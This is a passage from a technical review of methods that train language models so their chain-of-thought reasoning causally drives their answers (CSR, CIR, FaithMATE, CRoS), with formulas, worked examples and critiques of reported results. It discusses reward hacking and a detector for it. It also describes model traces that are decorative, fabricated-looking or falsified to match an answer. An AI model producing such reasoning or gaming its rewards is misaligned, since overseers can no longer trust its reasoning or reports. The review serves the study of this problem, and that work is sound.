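The reported compute overhead changed between versions. The first version describes CSR as lightweight because it needs only one extra forward pass (one more run of the model over the text) per example. The second version reports that the full method took 259 GPU-hours on GSM8K, compared with 135 for standard fine-tuning. A lighter variant took 147 GPU-hours and reached nearly the same COS (85.1% instead of 86.2%). The results in the table come from this variant. The abstract of the January 2026 version puts the overhead at about 9% and attributes the reduction to a warm-start curriculum and to optimizing on a subset of the tokens.

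The second version also changed the tasks, dropping PrOntoQA and Blocks World from its main results and adding HotpotQA, PubMedQA, the logic benchmark ProofWriter and the programming benchmark MBPP. The January 2026 abstract lists GSM8K, ProofWriter, HotpotQA and MBPP, and reports that the method transferred to other model families with 94.2% to 96.7% success. The second version also gives these figures, and in it COS rose by 53 points for Mistral-7B and by 58 for CodeLlama-13B.

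All these numbers are self-reported, and some of the paper's claims exceed the results in its tables. The abstracts of the first and third versions report gains of up to 70 points, but the largest gain in the first version's main table is 67.3, and the second version gives a range of 51.4 to 62.7 across model families. The second version's conclusion says that CSR improved COS by more than 60 points across seven domains, but its results include gains of 38.6 on PubMedQA and 16.6 on Natural Questions.

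The accuracy on GSM8K also looks too high. Standard fine-tuning gave Llama-2-13B 81.3% in this paper, whereas LLaMA-2-7B reached about 21% at best in the experiments by Paul and colleagues. A larger model and different training could explain part of that gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all 60 points. The second version states that the code will be released once the paper is accepted.

### A small independent trial

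*Measuring and Curing Reasoning Rigidity* (March 2026) compared five training methods, including a version of CSR, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been distilled, meaning it had learned from a larger model's output. The trial used 200 GSM8K problems and a single pass through the data. CSR did no better than plain GRPO.

This version of CSR removed a step from the trace instead of swapping an operator, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Removing a step introduces no contradiction, and the later steps often still contain the missing result, as in the baker's problem. The regularizer then provides little useful training signal.

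The trial also used much less training. Shihab and colleagues trained for three epochs. If they used all of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, their models processed more than 100 times as many examples as the models in the trial. With 200 test problems per method, two accuracies near 50% would also have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A null result on this scale is little evidence about whether operator swaps would work with a larger model and longer training, but it also gives no independent support to the gains of 60 points or more.

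## Rewarding sensitivity to truncation (Causal Importance of Reasoning)

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much of a trace a model needs before its final answer becomes probable. Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML 2026). They first used it to study how ordinary reinforcement learning affects traces, then added it to the reward. CSR needs rules for finding an operator to edit, but any trace can be cut short, so CIR applies equally to arithmetic, puzzles and word games.

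### What outcome rewards did to the traces

ReasoningGym is a library of more than 100 tasks in which programs generate the questions and grade the answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks that Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, could already solve some of the time. The tasks include rotating a matrix, decoding a Caesar cipher and solving a 4×4 sudoku. For each task, they trained the model with GRPO and an outcome reward on 20,000 questions, sampling eight responses per question and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

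CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A CIR of 0 means that cutting the trace does not change the answer's probability, so when the score is near 0, the answer is in effect fixed before the model writes the trace. Tasks that started with a higher CIR tended to finish with a higher one, but the correlation was moderate (0.40).

A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer wherever the trace states it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice from the trace, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. SR fell on 17 tasks. The two measures can disagree because the trace about Canberra could be clear to a reader and still have no effect on the model's answer.

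Some traces lost almost all their content, which an outcome reward does nothing to discourage. On the 4×4 sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would make each row, column and block contain the digits 1 to 4, but never placed a digit. Llama 3.2-3B, another model in the study, ended up answering futoshiki puzzles (grids with inequality signs between cells) after the trace "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

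The researchers also trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average 5 points less accurate than the models that answered directly. Where either score ended high, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is strong evidence because it doesn't involve truncation. If a model learns a task equally well by answering directly, the reasoning model probably did not need its trace.

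Greater accuracy did not reliably bring greater dependence on the reasoning. Across the 40 tasks, gains in accuracy barely correlated with gains in CIR (0.17) but did correlate with gains in SR (0.57). CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The diagnosis does not hold for every task. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, outcome rewards raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) also reports that training with outcome rewards substantially strengthened the causal structure of models' reasoning. Perhaps outcome rewards strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when a model cannot find the answer without working through the steps, and weaken it when the model can learn a shortcut. Many ReasoningGym tasks involve short manipulations of small inputs,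 where shortcuts are more likely to work.

### How the score works

Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's own answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens of its trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each probability defines a distribution with two outcomes, this answer or any other. The divergence is the uncertainty of the average of the two distributions, minus the average of their uncertainties:

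$$\text{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k + p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k) + H(p_T)}{2},$$

with $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that ten evenly spaced cuts through a trace give the answer a probability of 0.1 five times, 0.5 three times and 0.9 twice, and that the full trace also gives 0.9. For a cut at 0.1, the average of the two probabilities is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The distributions for 0.1 and 0.9 each have an uncertainty of 0.469, so the divergence is 0.531. The same calculation gives 0.147 for a cut at 0.5 and 0 for a cut at 0.9. The score is

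$$\frac{5 \times 0.531 + 3 \times 0.147 + 2 \times 0}{10} \approx 0.31.$$

If the probability is 0.9 at every cut, the score is 0.

CIR compares each cut with the end of the trace, which avoids a problem with the score that Ley and colleagues used to select traces: an answer that stays at a probability of 0.5 throughout gets 0.5 on their score but 0 on CIR. Unlike the divergence in CSR, CIR also has an upper limit, which falls as the model becomes less sure of its final answer, from 0.76 at a final probability of 0.9 to 0.31 at 0.5. However, the divergence counts a change in either direction, so a model that was confident early on can raise its score by becoming less sure at the end. If the probability is 0.9 at every cut but 0.5 after the full trace, the score is 0.147, compared with 0 if the probability had stayed at 0.9.

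The divergence also gives little weight to changes between tiny probabilities. It is 0.14 for a fall from 0.95 to 0.60, but 0.006 for a fall from 0.02 to 0.002. The drop in log-probability, which LIFT uses, is larger for the second fall.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar measure for a different purpose, detecting reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of solving the task. Its method, TRACE, cuts off the reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and plots the expected reward. A model that exploits a loophole can earn the reward after very little of its reasoning, so the area under this curve is large. TRACE flags a model if its area on harder problems exceeds that of a baseline. The baseline matters because a model may also answer early when a problem is easy. A low CIR can likewise result from either a loophole or an easy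 problem.

### Why late answers score well

The formula averages over the length of the trace, so each token counts according to how improbable the answer still is at that point, and tokens written after the answer becomes probable contribute almost nothing. A trace therefore scores higher for delaying the answer, whatever the text before it contains.

Suppose the model spends nine-tenths of its trace restating the baker's problem and planning, then does the whole calculation in the last tenth. If the answer has a probability of 0.1 at the first nine cuts and 0.9 at the last, the score is $9 \times 0.531 / 10 \approx 0.48$. The step-by-step trace in the earlier example would be easier for a reader to check, but it scored only 0.31 because each intermediate result makes the answer easier to predict.

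Like pruning and FRIT, the score discourages checks. If the step-by-step trace continued with a check half as long as the original reasoning, the same total divergence would be spread over 15 parts instead of 10, and the score would fall to about 0.21.

The formula has no length term, so a 30-token trace can score as high as a 1,000-token one. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that longer traces scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That correlation comes from models trained only on outcome rewards, some of which had traces that shrank to almost nothing, and it may not hold when CIR is itself the reward.

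### The score as a reward

For training, the researchers add the score to the outcome reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome reward} + \beta \times \text{CIR}.$$

Computing the score at every token would mean forcing up to 1,024 answers per response, so they cut the trace only at every tenth percentile. Among the values of $\beta$ they tried, 1.0 gave the best balance between the score and accuracy. They also ran a version that adds SR instead of this score, weighted in the same way, but it requires querying GPT-4o-mini for every response.

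The table shows the reward with $\beta = 1$ for four invented responses to the baker's problem. The last two columns give the rewards after GRPO normalizes them within the group.

| Response | CIR | Total reward | GRPO score, outcome only | GRPO score with CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates step by step and answers 18 | 0.31 | 1.31 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| States 18 at once, then explains it | 0 | 1.00 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
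| Restates the problem, calculates at the very end and answers 18 | 0.48 | 1.48 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Restates the problem and ends with an arbitrary 557 | 0.86 | 0.86 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

CIR breaks the tie between the three correct responses and discourages the one that states its answer first, as intended. However, it also rewards the delayed calculation more than the clear one.

The last row shows a second weakness, which is that the formula adds CIR whether or not the answer is correct. An arbitrary number is almost impossible to predict until the trace states it. If the probability of 557 is close to 0 at nine cuts and 0.99 at the end, the CIR score is 0.86, the highest in the group. The response still ranks last because a correct answer is worth a full point. But if every response in a group were wrong, only CIR would distinguish them, and GRPO would reinforce the least predictable ending.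 Adding CIR only for correct answers would prevent this.

### Effects on the traces and on accuracy

Yu and colleagues report that adding CIR to the reward raised CIR and usually raised SR too. Training on SR likewise raised CIR. The rise in SR is useful evidence that the model did more than learn to delay its answers, since delay alone would not necessarily produce traces from which another model could derive them. However, a trace could pass the SR test by simply repeating the question, so the researchers built a stricter version that also deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

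Final accuracy with CIR stayed close to that with outcome rewards alone. One set of runs seemed to show a small advantage for outcome rewards, so the team repeated the CIR training three more times with $\beta = 0.8$ and sampled eight answers per question. Final accuracies were again similar, although the model trained on outcome rewards alone learned faster at first. The later *CRoS* study by Yu and colleagues found that, compared with outcome rewards alone, the CIR reward cut Gemma-3-4B's traces from 1,890 tokens to 316 and lowered its out-of-domain accuracy from 41.8% to 34.2%.

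Neither CIR nor SR reliably improved accuracy on tasks that the original model almost never solved. Yu and colleagues explain that these rewards affect how a model uses and presents its reasoning but contain no information about how to solve the task. Judging from the table, another reason may be that most groups on such tasks contain only wrong answers, so the auxiliary reward supplies nearly all of the training signal.

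The paper includes sample traces that show both the benefit and the risk. On a matrix task, the model trained on outcome rewards described the operations it would carry out, while the model trained with CIR wrote out a matrix after each operation. Another task asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with CIR wrote two lists of unexplained numbers, beginning 992, 210 and 689, and concluded that the answer was 557. The trace looks like a calculation, but its numbers do not come from the question. This single example doesn't show how often this happened.

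GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the traces fit the better of these two examples. It judged whether each trace contained concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. Adding CIR or SR to the reward made steps and calculations more common, but the wording was less varied than after training on expert traces. The calculation rating only measures whether a calculation is present, so the lists that led to 557 would probably pass.

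### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues also tried a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They suspected that the model rarely wrote useful reasoning on some tasks. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, so it would have little useful reasoning to reinforce on those tasks.

The researchers chose eight tasks with CIR and SR close to 0 after outcome-reward training, including rotating a matrix, counting the ones in a binary number and solving Go problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote solutions to sample questions, instructed to explain each step as if teaching a student. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces, leaving out the separate final answers, and then continued with GRPO and the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives the approximate scores at the end of training.

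| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from a plateau of about 30% without expert traces to roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. The auxiliary rewards produced no comparable gain. A handful of examples is too few to teach a task, so they probably showed the model what a worked solution looks like, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that way of writing. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also scored higher after training on 8 or 64 expert traces.

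Ley and colleagues gained much less from fine-tuning on traces, and two differences may explain this. Their model had written the traces itself, so it could not learn a new way of solving a problem from them. Their examples also included the answers, which the model could learn to predict from the question alone, whereas training here rewards only the reasoning text.

However, expert traces require a stronger model that can already solve the task, whereas CIR needs only the model in training. A few expert traces could establish useful reasoning and CIR could preserve it, but the experiments test the two methods separately.

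### A truncation bonus for deciding when to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) uses truncation to train an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides whether to speak. The paper's data contain about 173,000 decisions from synthetic conversations, and speaking is correct in about 13% of them. The model is Qwen3-8B, which can either reason before deciding or decide directly.

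Their reward multiplies the outcome reward by a bonus:

$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}] \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if truncating the reasoning partway changes the decision and 0 if it does not. A correct decision that depends on the full trace earns 1.3, and a correct decision that survives truncation earns 1. A wrong decision earns nothing, however much it depends on the reasoning, so an arbitrary ending like 557 has no value here. The test is a yes-or-no one because probabilities were uninformative in this setting. The model gave its decision a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing.

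The bonus did not improve the decisions or make them depend more on the reasoning. The table gives the dependence gap and macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two kinds of decision so that the rare one counts equally. The F1 figures come from one run per reward.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.536 | +0.126 |
| Outcome reward, three runs | 0.520 | +0.046, −0.070, +0.110 |
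| Outcome reward with truncation bonus, three runs | 0.500 | +0.080, +0.110, +0.063 |

The dependence gap corrects for a confound in truncation. When Mendi and Bent cut the original model's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text of the same length, 40.3% changed. Much of the effect of truncation therefore comes from disturbing the usual format, which pushes the model toward how it behaves without reasoning, when it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The dependence gap is the difference between the filler and truncation percentages, 12.6 points, and measures how much the first half of the real reasoning held the model to its original decision.

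The bonus rewards any change after truncation, so a model can earn it by depending on the presence of a reasoning section without depending more on its content. When truncation changed a decision, the change was nearly always from silence to speaking, so the bonus must have gone mostly to correct decisions to stay silent.

GRPO also had little signal to learn from, because all eight responses received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, which made their normalized scores zero. In a further experiment, Mendi and Bent raised the sampling temperature, doubled the number of responses per group and trained for longer. This reduced the share of uninformative groups to about 3 in 16, but performance leveled off at the same point, so a lack of signal cannot be the whole explanation.

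There may also have been little room for improvement, because the original model already seems to reach its decision late in its reasoning, which is the behavior a truncation reward encourages. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the final decision from the model's internal activations. Until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, these did hardly better than a classifier given only the conversation, but by the end they were almost perfect.

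The table gives some evidence that the bonus increases the gap, which was positive in all three runs with the bonus and averaged 0.084, compared with 0.029 for the outcome reward alone. But the gap differs by up to 0.18 between runs with the outcome reward alone, so three runs per method are too few to establish a difference of 0.055. A comparison of one run from each method could have favored either.

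CIR also compares a truncated trace with a full one and has no filler control, so its gains could include the same format effect. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because SR also rose, and the SR verifier reads the finished trace, so how the model reacts to an interruption doesn't affect it. A reward could separate the format effect from the effect of the reasoning by subtracting the score that filler text of the same length produces, but this would roughly double the number of forced answers.

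## Ranking preference pairs by four perturbation tests (FaithMATE)

FaithMATE is a training procedure that works with any perturbation test that can score a trace. Sun and colleagues built it to find out whether a model trained on one test also improves on others. They used the four tests from Lanham and colleagues (early answering, adding mistakes, filler tokens and paraphrasing) and trained a separate model on each. Like FRIT, FaithMATE uses DPO on the model's own traces. FRIT rebuilds a trace until every step matters, while FaithMATE samples many traces and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

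### Building the pairs

The model writes 40 traces for each question at a temperature of 1.2, which makes them vary widely. One test then scores every trace. The highest-scoring trace becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. DPO trains on the pair, while SFT trains on the preferred trace alone, so comparing them shows what the rejected trace contributes.

The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Each OpenBookQA question came with a relevant fact, such as that friction stops a vehicle when it brakes.

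FaithMATE's early-answering test removed a third of the trace, and its filler-token test replaced every character with dots. For the other two tests, a helper model swapped one word for its opposite in one and reworded the whole trace in the other. The tested model then answered directly from the altered text, so these are fixed-continuation tests. After a one-word swap, the last line of the trace can still reveal the answer, as it can after CSR's operator swaps.

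The tests differ greatly in speed. On a high-end GPU, early answering took 0.04 seconds per trace, adding mistakes took 3.9 seconds and paraphrasing took 5.4 seconds. Sun and colleagues ruled out GRPO because it would have to run the tests throughout training. That is a good reason to avoid GRPO with the two slow tests, but not with early answering, which CIR already uses as a GRPO reward.

### The probability margin

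The score is the margin by which the answer's probability falls after the perturbation:

$$\text{margin} = p(a \mid q, r) - p(a \mid q, r').$$

Here $a$ is the model's own answer, $r$ the original trace and $r'$ the perturbed one, and the probabilities of the answer options add up to 1. One question asks whether wet, missing, worn or dry brake pads would stop a car quickest. If, to use invented numbers, the model gave "dry pads" a probability of 0.92 after the full trace, 0.55 after two-thirds of it and 0.40 after dots alone, the early-answering margin would be 0.37 and the filler-token margin 0.52. An average margin of 0.12 could mean that about one answer in eight depends entirely on the missing text, or that every answer depends on it slightly.

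The margin extends a score from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). That score uses the absolute change in the answer's probability, so it counts a rise as dependence too. In FaithMATE, a rise gives a negative score. The difference matters when a trace contradicts its own answer. One OpenBookQA question asks what decaying vegetation helps to make possible, and the supplied fact is that fossil fuels form from it. Before training, the Qwen model wrote that gas-powered motors had no specific connection to decaying vegetation, but it still chose them, which was correct. Removing part of this trace made the answer more probable, so the early-answering margin was −0.14. After training, the trace connected the motors to fossil fuels, and the margin rose to 0.99.

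Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether such scores can identify the right explanation. They edited a model's knowledge in two ways that led to the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edit might make Berlin the capital of France and another might make it London, so both edited models should answer no when asked whether it is Paris. A good score should rate the explanation about Berlin higher for the first model. All seven measures they tested, including the four used here, often did no better than a random choice, although continuous scores did better than yes-or-no ones. If this also holds for a model's own traces, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 40 may often differ for reasons other than faithfulness.

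### Why paraphrasing works the other way

Early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens remove or falsify content in the reasoning, so a fall in the answer's probability raises the score. Paraphrasing keeps the content, so the best score is zero, for an unchanged probability. Nearly all the average paraphrasing scores are negative, so the sign is presumably reversed for this test, with −0.02 meaning that rewording lowered the answer's probability by 0.02.

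A model can also pass the paraphrasing test perfectly by ignoring its trace, since rewording the trace then leaves its answer unchanged. The test makes sense only alongside one that requires the answer to be sensitive to the trace. On its own, it would rank traces that don't affect the answer above traces that do.

Training a model to be sensitive to changes in its reasoning can make it less steady when the reasoning is only paraphrased. Training on adding mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs, including all six on OpenBookQA. To check whether the helper model's rewording was at fault, the researchers inspected ten traces whose paraphrasing score had fallen and found that the rewording had generally kept the meaning. A model that learns to react when a word is replaced by its opposite may also learn to react when a word is replaced by a synonym.

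### Gains on the trained test

The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA after DPO. The last two rows are for merged models, which combine the parameter changes of two separately trained models.

| Test used for training | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 | 77 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 | 78 |
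| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 | 79 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 | 83 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 | 87 |
| Early answering + filler tokens | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 | not reported |
| Early answering + adding mistakes | 0.307 | 0.331 | 0.308 | −0.025 | not reported |

Training on adding mistakes nearly doubled that score, from 0.097 to 0.191. Training on early answering raised its score much less, from 0.121 to 0.148, and the model trained on filler tokens did better on early answering (0.167) than the model trained on it. Likewise, the model trained on early answering was the steadiest under paraphrasing. The difference between the two models on early answering may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for their gains overlap (0.011 to 0.044 for training on early answering and 0.009 to 0.090 for training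 on filler tokens).

The two tests may also be nearly the same in practice. On LogiQA, the untrained models scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.71 on both early answering and filler tokens, to two decimals. Removing a third of the trace did as much damage as replacing all of it. Either the last third settles the answer, or an unfinished trace disrupts the model much as dots do. Mendi and Bent found that filler text disrupts models when it replaces their reasoning.

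The researchers also read the Qwen traces that improved most. Training on early answering moved the decisive point later in the trace. For a question about what shows that fur color is inherited, the correct answer is that kittens look like their parents. The untrained model explained inheritance first and then went through the options. The trained model went through the options before reaching a conclusion, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The untrained model's trace contained no error, so the higher score rewards delay, as CIR does. Training on adding mistakes mostly removed repetition. In the eight cases where only this test showed a large gain, the average trace shrank from 899 to 730 characters and every answer stayed correct. With less repetition, the model has fewer places from which to recover the original information after a word is changed.

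### DPO compared with SFT

The average gain across all tests, including those a model had not trained on, was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with SFT. DPO improved the score it trained on in 29 of 30 runs and SFT in 26 of 30, including runs trained on a fifth measure based on unlearning. The next table shows the average gain on the trained test across the three models and two benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

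| Test | Average gain with SFT | Average gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Adding mistakes | −0.011 | 0.108 |
| Filler tokens | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.011 | 0.016 |

DPO's advantage over SFT comes mostly from the adding-mistakes test, where SFT worsened the score on average. SFT did slightly better on the filler-tokens test. Sun and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the contrast between the chosen and rejected traces. The traces fit this explanation, since a rejected trace full of repetition shows the model what to avoid. Ley and colleagues had no rejected traces, which may be one reason their gains were small.

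### Merged models

The researchers merged two models by weighting the parameter changes from each training run, adding them, and scaling the sum, which needs no further training. For Llama, merging the models trained on early answering and filler tokens gave about 0.38 on both tests, more than double the score of either model alone. The same combination was the best for Gemma (0.19 and 0.20) and Qwen (0.12 and 0.13).

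Sun and colleagues interpret these gains as synergy between objectives. For this pair, though, the two parameter changes point in moderately similar directions, so the gains could come from moving the model further along one direction, as a larger scaling factor or longer training would. Scaling up a single model's change by the same amount would test this.

All six merged Llama models were less steady under paraphrasing than the untrained model, so they had become more sensitive to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the changes to the model from training on paraphrasing point in a nearly opposite direction to the others and partly cancel them. They don't report the merged models' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the large scores come with fewer correct answers.

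### Transfer between tests

Training on one of the four tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with about half if training had no effect. Sun and colleagues also trained on a measure that removes a step's content from the model's parameters instead of from the reasoning text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought* because a model can reconstruct a deleted step from what it knows. They train the model to forget one step and check whether its answer changes. In FaithMATE, training on this measure raised scores on early answering and filler tokens in all 11 runs that the researchers counted, on adding mistakes in 8, and on paraphrasing in 6. They conclude that it transfers more consistently than the text-based tests, but they left out a twelfth run, in which all four scores fell,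 because of its poor results. The measure can also register a change when the forgotten step is irrelevant. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, found that forgetting steps changed LLaMA-3 8B's answers to 43.1% of OpenBookQA questions, while forgetting irrelevant steps changed 23.9%. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the FaithMATE study, acknowledges that the framework shows how the measures relate but cannot determine which of them captures genuine faithfulness.

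### Accuracy

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in all 30 runs, by an average of 7.8 points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA, it rose in 17 of 30 runs, and the average gains were 0.06 points with SFT and 0.07 with DPO. With 500 test questions, a single LogiQA accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these averages are effectively zero.

The margin gives no direct reason to expect a gain in accuracy, because it compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the correct one. A trace that leads to a wrong answer and scores 0.80 outranks one that leads to the right answer and scores 0.05. The ranking may even favor wrong answers, since a model that can already answer a question correctly is more likely to keep its answer without the trace.

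Training can make a model's reasoning match its answer by replacing a true statement with a false one, as one of the researchers' examples shows. Before training, the Qwen model reasoned that dry brake pads would stop the car quickest and then chose wet pads. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a "bonding agent", and chose wet pads again. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

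Making a trace consistent with its answer can also correct the answer, which may explain part of the gain. The margin can't exceed the answer's probability after the full trace, so a trace scores high only if it leaves the model confident. Low-scoring traces include those whose reasoning supports one option but which end with another. Of the 15 questions on which Qwen improved most on at least two tests, 4 originally had wrong answers even though the reasoning partly supported the right ones. Training the model to answer in line with its reasoning would help with such cases. The selection rule uses only the scores, so a pair may also contain traces with different answers, and DPO could then train the model to prefer the answer it reaches more confidently.

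But accuracy and dependence on the trace don't rise together, though they should if greater dependence were driving the accuracy gain. On OpenBookQA, SFT increased accuracy more than DPO did but increased dependence less. In the Llama table, the model trained on paraphrasing, the one test that doesn't reward sensitivity, gained the most accuracy. With DPO, the average gain on the trained test was 0.065 on LogiQA and 0.024 on OpenBookQA, but accuracy improved only on OpenBookQA.

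Practice is a more likely cause. Every run trains the model on its own worked answers to questions from the benchmark it is later tested on, which could teach it to use the supplied fact, go through the options in order and state its choice clearly. These habits would help more on OpenBookQA, where the fact often determines the answer, than on LogiQA, where the model has to work through an argument. Running the same training on randomly chosen traces, like the unselected set that Ley and colleagues used, would separate the effect of practice from that of the ranking.

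Part of the OpenBookQA gain may also come from a starting accuracy that was measured too low. Qwen gained the most, an average of 12.6 points with SFT and 9.3 with DPO, from a starting accuracy of 79.2%. But in the analysis of individual traces on 100 OpenBookQA questions, the untrained model's accuracy was about 89%. That ten-point difference is larger than a sample of 100 questions would usually produce by chance. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, much of Qwen's improvement disappears.

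## Rewarding sensitivity to step order (CRoS), and a comparison of rewards

Truncating a trace or inserting errors changes both its content and how its steps connect. CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs) changes only the order of the steps and, like CIR, adds the resulting score to an outcome reward in GRPO. Yu and colleagues at the University of North Carolina published it in October 2026 and compared it with four other rewards on the same model. The CIR paper's first author is also named Yu, but that paper comes from a different team at Stanford.

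### Why change only the order

Truncating a trace can change the answer because the model was following the argument, or because the cut removed a useful cue, such as the line that states the result. Inserted errors are ambiguous in the same way, because a model may copy a false number whether or not it was reasoning from the original one. Yu and colleagues argue that training makes this problem worse, since a model can raise its score by changing what it writes. If its trace contains little useful information, its answer is close to a guess and will probably change wherever the trace is cut.

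To show the problem, they inserted one sentence that gives away the answer at different points in a trace and left the other steps unchanged. They expected a good score to stay about the same wherever the sentence appeared. The early answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. CRoS is a drop in log-probability and the other two are shares of changed answers, so the widths of their ranges can't be compared directly. As a percentage of the lowest value, the range was about 70% for CRoS, 50% for adding mistakes and 170% for early answering. Shuffling also moves the inserted sentence, so its original position can hardly affect CRoS. It is also debatable whether a truncation score should stay constant here, since a model that reads the answer in the first line needs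 the rest of the trace less.

### Scrambling a trace

CRoS treats each non-empty line of the trace as a step and shuffles the lines at random. Some shuffles barely disturb the order, so the procedure checks each one with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of steps. If $C$ pairs keep their original relative order, $D$ pairs are reversed and the trace has $t$ steps, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{t(t-1)/2}.$$

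The original order has a $\tau$ of 1, a complete reversal has −1, and random orders average 0. CRoS accepts a shuffle if its $\tau$ is at most 0.3. If none of 200 attempts meets this threshold, it uses the shuffle with the lowest $\tau$. It skips traces with fewer than four steps.

The baker's problem has four steps, which form six pairs. Swapping the first two steps reverses one pair and gives $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$, so CRoS rejects that order. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 reverses three pairs and gives $\tau = 0$, so it passes. Of the 24 possible orders, 15 pass.

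Two accepted shuffles, $r'_1$ and $r'_2$, then give the score

$$F = \ell(r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(r'_1) + \ell(r'_2)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens, under a frozen copy of the model from before training. Suppose this copy gives 18 a probability of 0.95 after the original trace, 0.80 after the order 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0.70 after a complete reversal. The score is $-0.05 - \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.22 - 0.36) \approx 0.24$. Each score takes three runs of the frozen model over existing text, whereas adding mistakes requires the model to write new continuations.

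CSR tests the model in training, which can therefore lower its loss by becoming easier to confuse. CRoS prevents this because only a frozen copy of the starting model reads the scrambled traces. The drawback is that the score measures how much the starting model needs the lines in order, which may diverge during training from how much the model in training depends on its trace. Yu and colleagues report accuracy, trace quality and reactions to hints after training, but they do not measure whether the trained models' own answers depend more on their traces.

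### Ranking the correct responses

CRoS turns these scores into ranks before using them as a reward. Among the $n$ correct responses to a question, the one with rank $k$ (1 for the lowest score) receives

$$0.3 \times \left(\frac{2(k-1)}{n-1} - 1\right),$$

which runs from −0.3 to +0.3. Wrong responses receive nothing from CRoS. Every response can also earn 0.2 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

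The table shows an invented group of eight responses to the baker's problem, five of them correct and all well formatted. The last two columns show the rewards after GRPO's normalization.

| Response | CRoS score $F$ | Ranking reward | Total reward | GRPO score, outcome only | GRPO score with CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, A | 1.10 | +0.30 | 1.50 | +0.77 | +1.32 |
| Correct, B | 0.60 | +0.15 | 1.35 | +0.77 | +1.02 |
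| Correct, C | 0.24 | 0 | 1.20 | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Correct, D | 0.02 | −0.15 | 1.05 | +0.77 | +0.44 |
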